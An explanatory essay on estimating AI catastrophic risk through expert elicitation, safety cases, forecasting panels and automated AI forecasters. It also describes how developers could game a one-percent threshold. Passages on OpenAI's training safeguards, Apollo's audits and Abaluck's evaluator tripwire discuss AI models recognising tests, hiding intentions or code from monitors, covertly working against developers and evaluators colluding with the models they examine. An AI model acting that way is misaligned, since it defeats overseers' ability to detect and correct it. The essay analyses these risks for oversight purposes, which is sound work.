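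Nobody has a formula that turns an AI model's test scores into risk, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* relies on expert judgment, as the nuclear industry also does. For each value in the risk model, the paper's analysts choose an indicator, which is a set of benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. Experts look at a task, assume an attacker has an AI model that can do it, consider which obstacles the attacker could then overcome, and estimate the value. They repeat this for five levels of capability.

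In a procedure that comes from a method called IDEA, the experts make their estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then estimate again. The analysts combine the second set. For each estimate, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values as well as a best guess, because people who start with a single number tend to give intervals that are too narrow. A model often contains tens of values. With 30 values and five levels, each expert would have to make 150 estimates per round.

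The analysts then connect the values in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that lead into it. A computer draws a random value for every variable from its range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. The network can also represent dependencies, such as between an attacker's skill at evading safeguards and their skill at carrying out an attack, but only if the analysts include them.

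A smaller study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried linking test scores to probabilities. Experts at a workshop used Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, to estimate probabilities in a cyberattack scenario. The participants included researchers from Inria, the French computer science institute, and from the technology company Cisco. The research team calls the result a preliminary demonstration and suggests that others try more participants, longer discussions and more rounds of estimates. The team also believes that its distribution could give indicative probabilities for future AI models, based on their Cybench scores.

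That last step needs caution because the experts in such a study state what they believe a score implies, and nobody has yet checked these beliefs against enough real attacks to know how good they are. Touzet and colleagues list "validated mappings" from laboratory tests to real-world risk among what future researchers still have to produce. Scores also stop tracking risk when AI models can solve nearly every task in the benchmark, because a later model may then be much more useful to attackers without scoring any higher.

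The cyber models also estimate something different from what a limit on catastrophes restricts. Their results include the proportionate increase in expected harm due to AI and the tactics for which AI helps attackers most. A security team could use these to decide what to defend first. But a 50 percent increase in expected harm from, say, ransomware might come entirely from more small attacks, leaving the chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people unchanged. To compare such a model's results with a one percent limit, an analyst would need to know how much AI increases the frequency of the largest attacks, for which past data are scarcest.

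Because experts are slow and expensive, researchers have started to use language models in their place. SaferAI used them alongside its human experts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) used language models for every expert in a similar procedure, and argues that outsiders can reproduce the results and may find the reasoning easier to follow. This is an advantage over a private meeting of experts. However, several copies of one language model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Outsiders have a further reason for doubt if the language models come from the developer whose risk is being estimated.

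### The Reactor Safety Study

The best-known attempt to calculate the risk of a new technology this way was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led a team that modelled two American reactors in detail. The team drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each protection works. For each protection they drew a fault tree, which works backwards from the loss of that protection to the failures of pumps, valves, power supplies and people that could cause it. They took many of the failure rates from past records of such parts.

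The team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. It estimated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people would happen about once in a million years across 100 reactors, roughly as often as a meteorite strike that killed as many. It estimated that its probabilities were uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction.

Critics attacked the numbers, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In its 1978 report, the group praised the method and recommended using it more widely. But the group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed the stated error ranges were in general "greatly understated". It also found the calculations very hard to follow. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate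 of overall risk reliable.

The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The study had not predicted it, but had concluded that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe ruptures regulators had concentrated on. The accident, which involved a stuck valve and operators' mistakes, fitted that conclusion. The study had therefore helped identify where the danger lay, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable. After the accident the NRC used such models much more, and in 1988 it asked the companies running nuclear plants to examine each plant for its own weak points.

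It is still hard to say whether the total was right. In 1982 Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka used accident precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate between about 2 and 4 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, dozens of times the study's figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The industry thought this estimate far too high. American reactors of the type that Rasmussen's team studied have since accumulated more than 4,000 reactor-years, with one partial meltdown. If the true rate had always been 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one such accident in 4,000 reactor-years would be about 18 percent, so the record is some evidence against the study's figure but does not refute it.

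AI analysts start from a worse position than Rasmussen's team. Reactors have blueprints and failure records for their parts, whereas developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it. Unlike pumps, attackers look for ways around the safety system, and some AI agents have done so too. If experienced engineers with good data gave error ranges that were too narrow, a claim that an AI risk model is accurate within a factor of five deserves suspicion.

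Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements. A system must meet each such requirement however unlikely the event it guards against. For example, a nuclear plant may have to withstand a specified accident. The researchers argue that AI needs both as well, but that the opacity of current AI models makes strong guarantees hard to give, and they call for research into provably safe AI systems.

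### The chance that the argument is wrong

An error range covers mistakes in the values, but not a missing scenario, a wrong assumption about attackers or an arithmetic error. Physicists had argued that there was only a minute probability that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would destroy the Earth. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), written by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg after the debate over that risk, pointed out that the physicists' argument could be flawed, and that the chance of a flaw might be far larger than the probability they had given.

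If $A$ stands for the argument being sound and $X$ for the catastrophe, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 percent. The total risk is $0.95 \times 0.000001 + 0.05 \times 0.01$, or about 0.05 percent, which is about 500 times the argument's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Making the one-in-a-million estimate more precise would hardly change the total, so the developer would do better to look for flaws in the argument.

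Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distinguish errors in the theory, in the model that applies it and in the calculation. Even excellent scientists make such errors. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, largely because they had assumed one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. A range around their estimate would have helped only if it had been wide enough to cover a reaction they had dismissed.

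Whether a developer meets a limit as loose as 1 percent depends heavily on how high the risk is if its risk model is wrong. Suppose the model gives a risk of 0.5 percent per year and has a 10 percent chance of missing something important. If the risk in that case would be 1 percent, the total is 0.55 percent and the developer meets the limit. If it would be 10 percent, the total is 1.45 percent and the developer exceeds the limit. The model can't supply the risk that applies only when the model is wrong, so that figure has to come from another source, such as forecasts that people make without a detailed model.

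A flaw could also make the estimate too high, but that possibility does little to offset the chance that it is too low. Correcting an estimate of 0.5 percent can lower it by at most half a percentage point but could raise it by many.

### Why longer safety cases score lower

A safety case sets out every step of an argument, which makes it easier to look for flaws. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model cannot perform" a certain harmful task. Evidence, such as a test result, supports the claim, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough. Large claims rest on smaller ones, and the smallest rest directly on evidence.

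Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence such a structure deserves. They used part of a cyberattack safety case whose main claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The argument for this claim fails unless two others are true. The system must not help attackers with conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and it must pose no risk of new kinds of attack.

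They combined the confidence in individual parts in two ways. In the product method, they multiplied the parts' probabilities, assuming the parts were independent. In the sum-of-doubts method, they added up the doubts and subtracted the total from 100 percent, which gives a lower limit on confidence in the whole even if the doubts are related. Their fragment had seven parts, so 95 percent confidence in the whole required 99.3 percent in each part by either method, since $0.993^7$ is about 0.95 and seven doubts of 0.7 percent add up to about 5 percent.

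The same arithmetic for longer cases, by the product method, gives:

| Parts that must all hold | Confidence in the whole if each part has 95% | Confidence each part needs for 95% in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 8% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.95% |

Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to reach such levels of confidence in any part of a safety case that concerns an uncertain future event, and they expect a complete safety case to be even harder than their fragment. An expert may be 95 percent sure that attackers won't find a certain trick, but few people can tell 99.7 percent confidence from 99.9 percent.

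Splitting a case into more parts lowers its score by exposing doubts that were there all along, so the lower score isn't a reason to write a shorter case. A reader might give 95 percent to a case with one part, "our tests would have revealed any dangerous ability", without thinking about what it assumes. Splitting it up shows that it assumes the testers chose relevant tasks, the AI model performed as well as it could, and nobody will improve the model much after release. If regulators rewarded high scores, they would encourage developers to hide these assumptions again.

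Developers can raise the score by supporting one claim with several arguments. If two independent arguments would each be enough to support the claim, and each has an 80 percent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is $1 - 0.2^2$, or 96 percent. Barrett and colleagues mention this as a way their result might improve. It works poorly when the arguments share an assumption, for instance that the AI model doesn't recognise tests.

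Having 95 percent confidence in a safety case also does not mean there is a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues compare the confidence to a weather forecaster's record, where the forecast is "sunny tomorrow" and 95 percent is how often such forecasts turn out to be right. A developer can make a strong claim, such as "no cyber risk", with lower confidence, or a weaker claim with higher confidence. Barrett and colleagues give an example of a weaker claim in the form of a risk threshold, that the probability of harm above a stated number of lives is no more than a stated percentage.

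A safety case could have as its main claim that the risk is below the one percent limit, and use a risk model as evidence. This would fit the view of Touzet and colleagues that risk models should feed into safety cases, and that a safety case can't replace a risk model because it doesn't aim to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihood and severity. Suppose the case puts the risk at 0.5 percent per year and warrants 95 percent confidence. By the formula of Ord and his co-authors, the overall annual risk is below 1 percent only if the risk is below 10.5 percent in the event that the case is wrong.

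Engineering standards for cars and aircraft specify how much assurance work each level of danger requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about safety cases for it "nascent". An AI safety case also goes out of date quickly. Lee and colleagues point out that the justification for a conventional system largely stays fixed until the design changes, while an AI system's risks shift when someone fine-tunes it, connects it to new tools or updates its underlying model. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless recommend assessing confidence in a safety case, mainly because looking for doubts improves the case even when the final number isn't credible.

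### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI began to apply the idea to its own training runs in 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, argues that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well, without structured safety documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability.

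The guidelines have three technical parts. Staff try to keep a model from learning harmful behaviour by looking for flawed training tasks that reward cheating and tracking whether the model recognises tests. They contain the model by securing the isolated environments in which it runs, which they also attack themselves to find gaps. They also monitor its actions, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models. They therefore don't address people who might misuse a model after release.

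Unlike the parts of Barrett and colleagues' fragment, these protections back one another up, so a disaster during training requires all three to fail. If each had a 10 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance that all fail would be 0.1 percent. But suppose that a harmful model produced by the training is also good at hiding its intentions, so that monitoring fails half the time. The chance then rises to $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.1$, or 0.5 percent. In November, OpenAI wrote that effective monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. A safety case would have to show how likely the protections are to fail together.

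The guidelines also set out how people can challenge the safety case, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI is supposed to be ready to pause every affected run at once.

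A dissent is a sensible safeguard against a flawed argument, since a second person may see a gap that the first one missed. But neither a dissent nor a veto produces a probability, so neither can show whether a run meets a one percent limit. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it fully carried out the guidelines, but doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about OpenAI's habit of enumerating dangers. A list of dangers can leave one out, just as a risk model can miss a scenario.

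By November 18, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that on November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside organisations whose assessments would complement the safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

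If the four claims were independent and each deserved 95 percent confidence, the chance that all of them are true would be about 81 percent. But they aren't independent, because a model that hides its reasoning could pass the tests and leave no trace of an attempt during internal use. If the claim about detection is false, much of the evidence for the claims about tests and internal use is lost.

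## Estimates taken from forecasters and expert panels

A risk model leaves out any danger that nobody listed, and it can't supply the risk if the model itself is wrong. One way around both problems is to ask well-informed people directly for the probability of a catastrophe. They can allow for surprises without naming them, and they don't need a theory of how the disaster would unfold. But outsiders have little to check, because a forecast such as "2 percent by 2050" is a single overall judgment, without the separate expert estimates that a critic could dispute in a risk model.

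### The main exercises

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with FRI, describes four stages of forecasting and debate among 169 people. About half were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on ordinary questions, and the rest were experts on AI and other dangers. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.1 percent for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity by 2100 and 0.38 percent for extinction, figures cited in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The AI experts' median for extinction was higher, at 3 percent, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

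FRI regularly surveys a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a span of five years. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (FRI, 2026) gives the experts' probabilities as 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100.

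The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median for 2050 was 1 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 5 percent if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert in the same survey gave a 62 percent chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

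*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is unusual in asking for a yearly risk. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent per year, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The models would then add 1.2 percentage points, slightly more than a limit of one point on added risk would allow.

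In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, the experts thought a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, was more than 10 percent likely within five years under business as usual. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm that "could kill millions", although a purely financial disaster could also count under the study's definition.

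Some prominent individuals give higher figures. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent. According to FRI, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly.

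### Which side of one percent

If a forecast gives probability $P$ over $T$ years, the constant yearly risk that would produce it is

$$r = 1 - (1-P)^{1/T}$$

In the table, $T$ is the time from the survey date to the end of the year named. The table omits Hinton's figure because he gave no period.

| Respondents | Event | Forecast | Average per year | Side of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | Below |
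| Tournament superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2.1% by 2100 | 0.03% | Below |
| Tournament AI experts | AI causes extinction | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | Below |
| FRI's expert panel | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030 | 0.07% | Below |
| FRI's expert panel | The same | 2% by 2050 | 0.08% | Below |
| FRI's expert panel, assuming rapid progress | The same | 5% by 2050 | 0.2% | Below |
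| Amodei | Extinction | 25% in a "few decades" | 1.4% over 20 years, 0.7% over 40 | Depends on the period |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1.05% | Above |
| Biosecurity experts, assuming stronger AI | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 | 1.5% per year | 1.5% | Above |
| The 272 experts, for each of 18 risks | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | Over 10% in five years | Over 2.1% | Above |
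| FRI's expert panel | AI event kills 50 or does $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% | Above |

The definition of the event matters at least as much as the choice of forecaster. FRI's panel gave a yearly risk almost fifty times higher for the small disaster than for the huge one. A disaster that kills 1,000 people falls between the two in size, so the panel's answers are consistent with a risk above or below the limit.

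One percent may also be too high a limit for a catastrophe this large. Anderson-Samways and colleagues propose lowering the limit in proportion to the death toll, so 1 percent per year for 1,000 deaths becomes about 1 in 80 million for 800 million deaths. The panel's forecast of 0.08 percent, or about 1 in 1,200, is about a twelfth of the flat 1 percent limit but about 66,000 times the proportional one.

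An average can also hide a year of higher risk. If half of the panel's 2 percent fell in a single year of very rapid progress, that year's risk would reach the 1 percent limit. The biosecurity estimate covers every human-caused epidemic, and the other forecasts cover AI as a whole, so a figure above 1 percent doesn't show that any single developer is over its own limit.

A forecast may already include the precautions the forecaster expects, as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out. If we were sure of deflecting any large asteroid, we would forecast almost no risk from asteroids, but we would still need to deflect them. Some members of FRI's panel did assume future precautions, expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. A developer could not reasonably cite their low forecasts as a reason to oppose those rules.

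### Why a good record may not carry over

Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that are resolved soon. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Both periods are much shorter than the almost 9,000 days until the end of 2050.

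The usual scores are also barely affected by errors about rare events. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. The first forecaster's penalty is 0.0001 and the second's is practically zero. Luck on everyday questions can easily change a forecaster's score by more than that.

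Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports that probability, while the second never reports less than 1 percent. If they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would have the better Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

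That conclusion is too strong. The number is large mostly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. A tester could instead give the second forecaster 2,000 questions about events that each have a true probability under 1 percent, averaging 0.5 percent. About ten of the events would happen, but the forecaster would have predicted 20. If those predictions were right, there would be only about a 1 percent chance of seeing ten or fewer. It would be harder to find rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe, and someone who is well calibrated on floods and coups may still be badly wrong about AI.

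FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds during debate, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Those who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear disasters, so their answers probably reflect a general outlook as well as evidence about AI. FRI later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. FRI traced many of their disagreements to broader differences in worldview.

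Forecasts that run to 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe, but their skill at predicting other participants' answers doesn't necessarily mean they understood the risk better. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the published medians may now anchor later forecasts. Future panels could then agree more closely without having learned anything new.

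Forecasters also have a poor record on AI itself. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. For example, a forecast from the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous hard math problems, within the year. Some experts told him that the yearly underestimates could reflect one large error, since many AI abilities improve together, and needn't continue. If they do continue, risk forecasts that assume slow progress will probably be too low, since FRI's panel gave a five times higher risk by 2050 for rapid progress than for slow.

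### Should such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs more than a forecaster's estimate before it restricts what people may do. It must be able to justify the restriction to those it would hurt, such as companies that would benefit from openly released models. They see three ways to justify a probability, and think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Inductive estimates rely on past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no record of AI systems that nearly caused human extinction. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are too different from AI to serve as past cases. Deductive estimates rely on a theory. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out how big an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable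 theory of technological progress and politics. That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think a forecaster's track record doesn't make up for missing reasons when the forecasts are about rare and unique events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules also encourage higher estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer giving a higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons the risk might be underestimated too, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions.

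In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor stand by their original essay and call today's estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general. Both think forecasts of AI's economic effects or test scores can be useful, and Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel and helped write the paper that introduced it.

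One possible reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is to use past catastrophes and extinctions as a reference class. *Forecasting AI (Overview)* describes this approach, because most expert forecasters treat such base rates as the natural starting point. It works better for some dangers than for others. An expert on epidemics can start from the risk without AI and estimate how much AI advice would help an attacker. No such starting point exists for an AI system that escapes human control, so the objection is much stronger in that case.

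Another reader of the essay replied that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what restrictions would do to it. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

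People who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide what to do about it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that whenever we make a decision, we implicitly forecast what is likely to happen. Even Narayanan and Kapoor use a number to make a point about values. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic, which implies a figure of around 0.015 percent.

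The critique also applies to developers. A company that claims its annual risk of catastrophe is under one percent is asserting a probability too, and asking the public to bear the risk if it is wrong. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, it owes the public a justification that it can't currently give. They are right that a panel's median isn't a measurement, and it would be a poor basis for clearing or banning a model. But a regulator could reasonably use a high forecast as a reason to examine a model more closely.

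### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, FRI began publishing forecasts made by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four highest-scoring models on a general index of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, chooses sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median of the four answers.

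On September 10, the median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 percent of humanity was 0.01 percent within twelve months, 0.47 percent by the end of 2030 and 6 percent by the end of 2050. The 2050 figure is three times the expert panel's but averages only about 0.25 percent per year. The four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). Harford's column, published on September 23, gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5 percent. If the median really fell by more than a point in two weeks, that would be a large change for a forecast about 2050.

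AIRO also includes questions about smaller harms, at thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford sees this as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and might learn something from them about larger risks. FRI could eventually check whether the models' forecasts of such losses are accurate.

So far, the main evidence for trusting AIRO comes from ordinary questions. In July 2026, FRI announced that an AI model's scores on its ForecastBench test were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. Alexander lists several kinds of question for which this success is unproven, and AIRO's forecast for 2050 involves two of them, questions about the distant future and about AI progress.

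Another weak point is conditional forecasting, which means estimating how likely one event is if another happens. When FRI tested AI models on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. AIRO relies on such questions to estimate how the risk changes if AI improves unexpectedly fast, in which case its forecast for 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67 percent. FRI is working on a better test of conditional forecasting. It is also using the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

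### A forecast as a tripwire

The economist Jason Abaluck proposes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026) that automated forecasts trigger regulation. He argues that tripwires based on demonstrated capabilities may come too late, because a dangerous change could happen in an ability that nobody measures. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting models, called evaluators, and give them read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer followed its plans.

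If the estimate exceeded a set level, the developer would have to pause work on more advanced models while people carried out an extensive audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period. The estimate must include the condition "if the developer carries on", because otherwise an evaluator that expected the tripwire to work would forecast little danger, and the tripwire would never go off.

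Abaluck's example shows how exact the questions would have to be. Forecasters would estimate the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 1, 2029, if OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 by June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The incident counts only if access to the model was a necessary or substantial cause. This wording specifies the severity and the model's causal role, which "one percent per year" leaves open.

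He says that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within the next year would clearly require immediate action, but he leaves the level that should trigger a pause to separate analysis. He also suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate risks. Under that rule, a developer with five independent risks of 0.9 percent each would meet a one percent limit, although the combined risk is about 4.4 percent.

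Abaluck proposes first testing whether inside information helps the evaluators beat public forecasts of things like release dates and the scores of unreleased models. They would then forecast possible precursors of disaster, such as biosecurity failures and AI models' ability to speed up the training of other models, and their results would have to compare well with those of superforecasters and prediction markets. These tests are sensible, and many of the questions would resolve quickly. But the tests cover frequent events, so they would not show whether an evaluator that predicts release dates well can also predict a pandemic.

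Protecting trade secrets would also make the estimates harder to justify to the public. The evaluators would run in sealed environments and release only probabilities, with explanations that only the regulator could read. A government would then be stopping a company's work because of a number whose basis the public couldn't examine, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

### When the forecasters share the fault

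AIRO asks AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic how likely AI is to cause a disaster. The models probably learned from much of the same text, and they search the web, so they can presumably find the human panels' medians. Their agreement with one another or with the experts is therefore only weak evidence that their estimates are right. Alexander asked FRI's researchers what happens when someone tells a model to assume that progress will be fast. They said it just raises its answers to all questions about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

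The worst case is a flaw that makes AI dangerous and also makes its forecasts too low. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that current models are secretly willing to act against people. If they aren't, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent per year, and if they are, it is 20 percent. The overall risk is

$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% \approx 1.1\%$$

which is over the limit. Evaluators that had the same flaw and hid it would report 0.1 percent. So would honest evaluators that had never considered the possibility. A tripwire at one percent would stay silent in exactly the situation it was meant to catch.

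A median helps only if most of the models are sound. With four models, the median is the average of the middle two answers. If each model's honest answer would be 6 percent but two give zero instead, the median falls to 3 percent. At AIRO's launch, each of the two companies had made two of the four models.

To guard against collusion, Abaluck would use evaluators of different origins, keep developers from learning which ones, and sound an alarm at any sign of communication between an evaluator and the models it examines. He thinks regulators probably can't entirely prevent models from hiding code from the evaluators, so the evaluators should allow for this in their forecasts. But an evaluator can't easily estimate how much it has missed. For now he would add less frequent forecasts from human superforecasters. They are slower and have less inside information, but their mistakes are less likely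 to have the same cause as the danger.

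## How a developer could claim to meet the threshold without meeting it

Even honest evaluators at a company can underestimate risk through a series of choices about what to count and how to estimate it. They may be able to defend each choice separately.

Suppose analysts put the risk of an AI-assisted catastrophe at 3 percent per year for the whole industry, which offers three equally capable models. The developer of one model argues that half of the risk comes from tools that already existed, and divides the rest equally among the three models:

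$$\frac{3\% \times 0.5}{3} = 0.5\%$$

The developer then announces that its model's risk is half the one percent limit. Nobody has run a new test or improved a safeguard, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is still 3 percent.

| | Total risk | Risk added to existing tools |
|---|---|---|
| All three models | 3% | 1.5% |
| One model | 1% | 0.5% |

The developer needs both adjustments to get below the limit. Subtracting the share for existing tools lowers the figure from 3 percent to only 1.5 percent, and dividing by three alone lowers it to exactly 1 percent. A simple precaution is to make developers publish the figure before and after each adjustment, so that readers see 3 percent, 1.5 percent and 0.5 percent together. This would take little effort, although journalists would probably still quote only the last figure.

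### Choosing what to count

A developer could claim to meet the threshold by defining "catastrophe" narrowly. Suppose its analysts find a 2 percent annual chance of a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people, and a 0.2 percent chance of one that kills at least 10,000. If the threshold lies between those figures, the developer passes if it counts only the larger disaster as a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, warned that a company could argue for a higher death toll to put its system in a lower risk class. A company could also count only disasters that AI "directly" causes, which would leave out any in which AI was one of several contributors.

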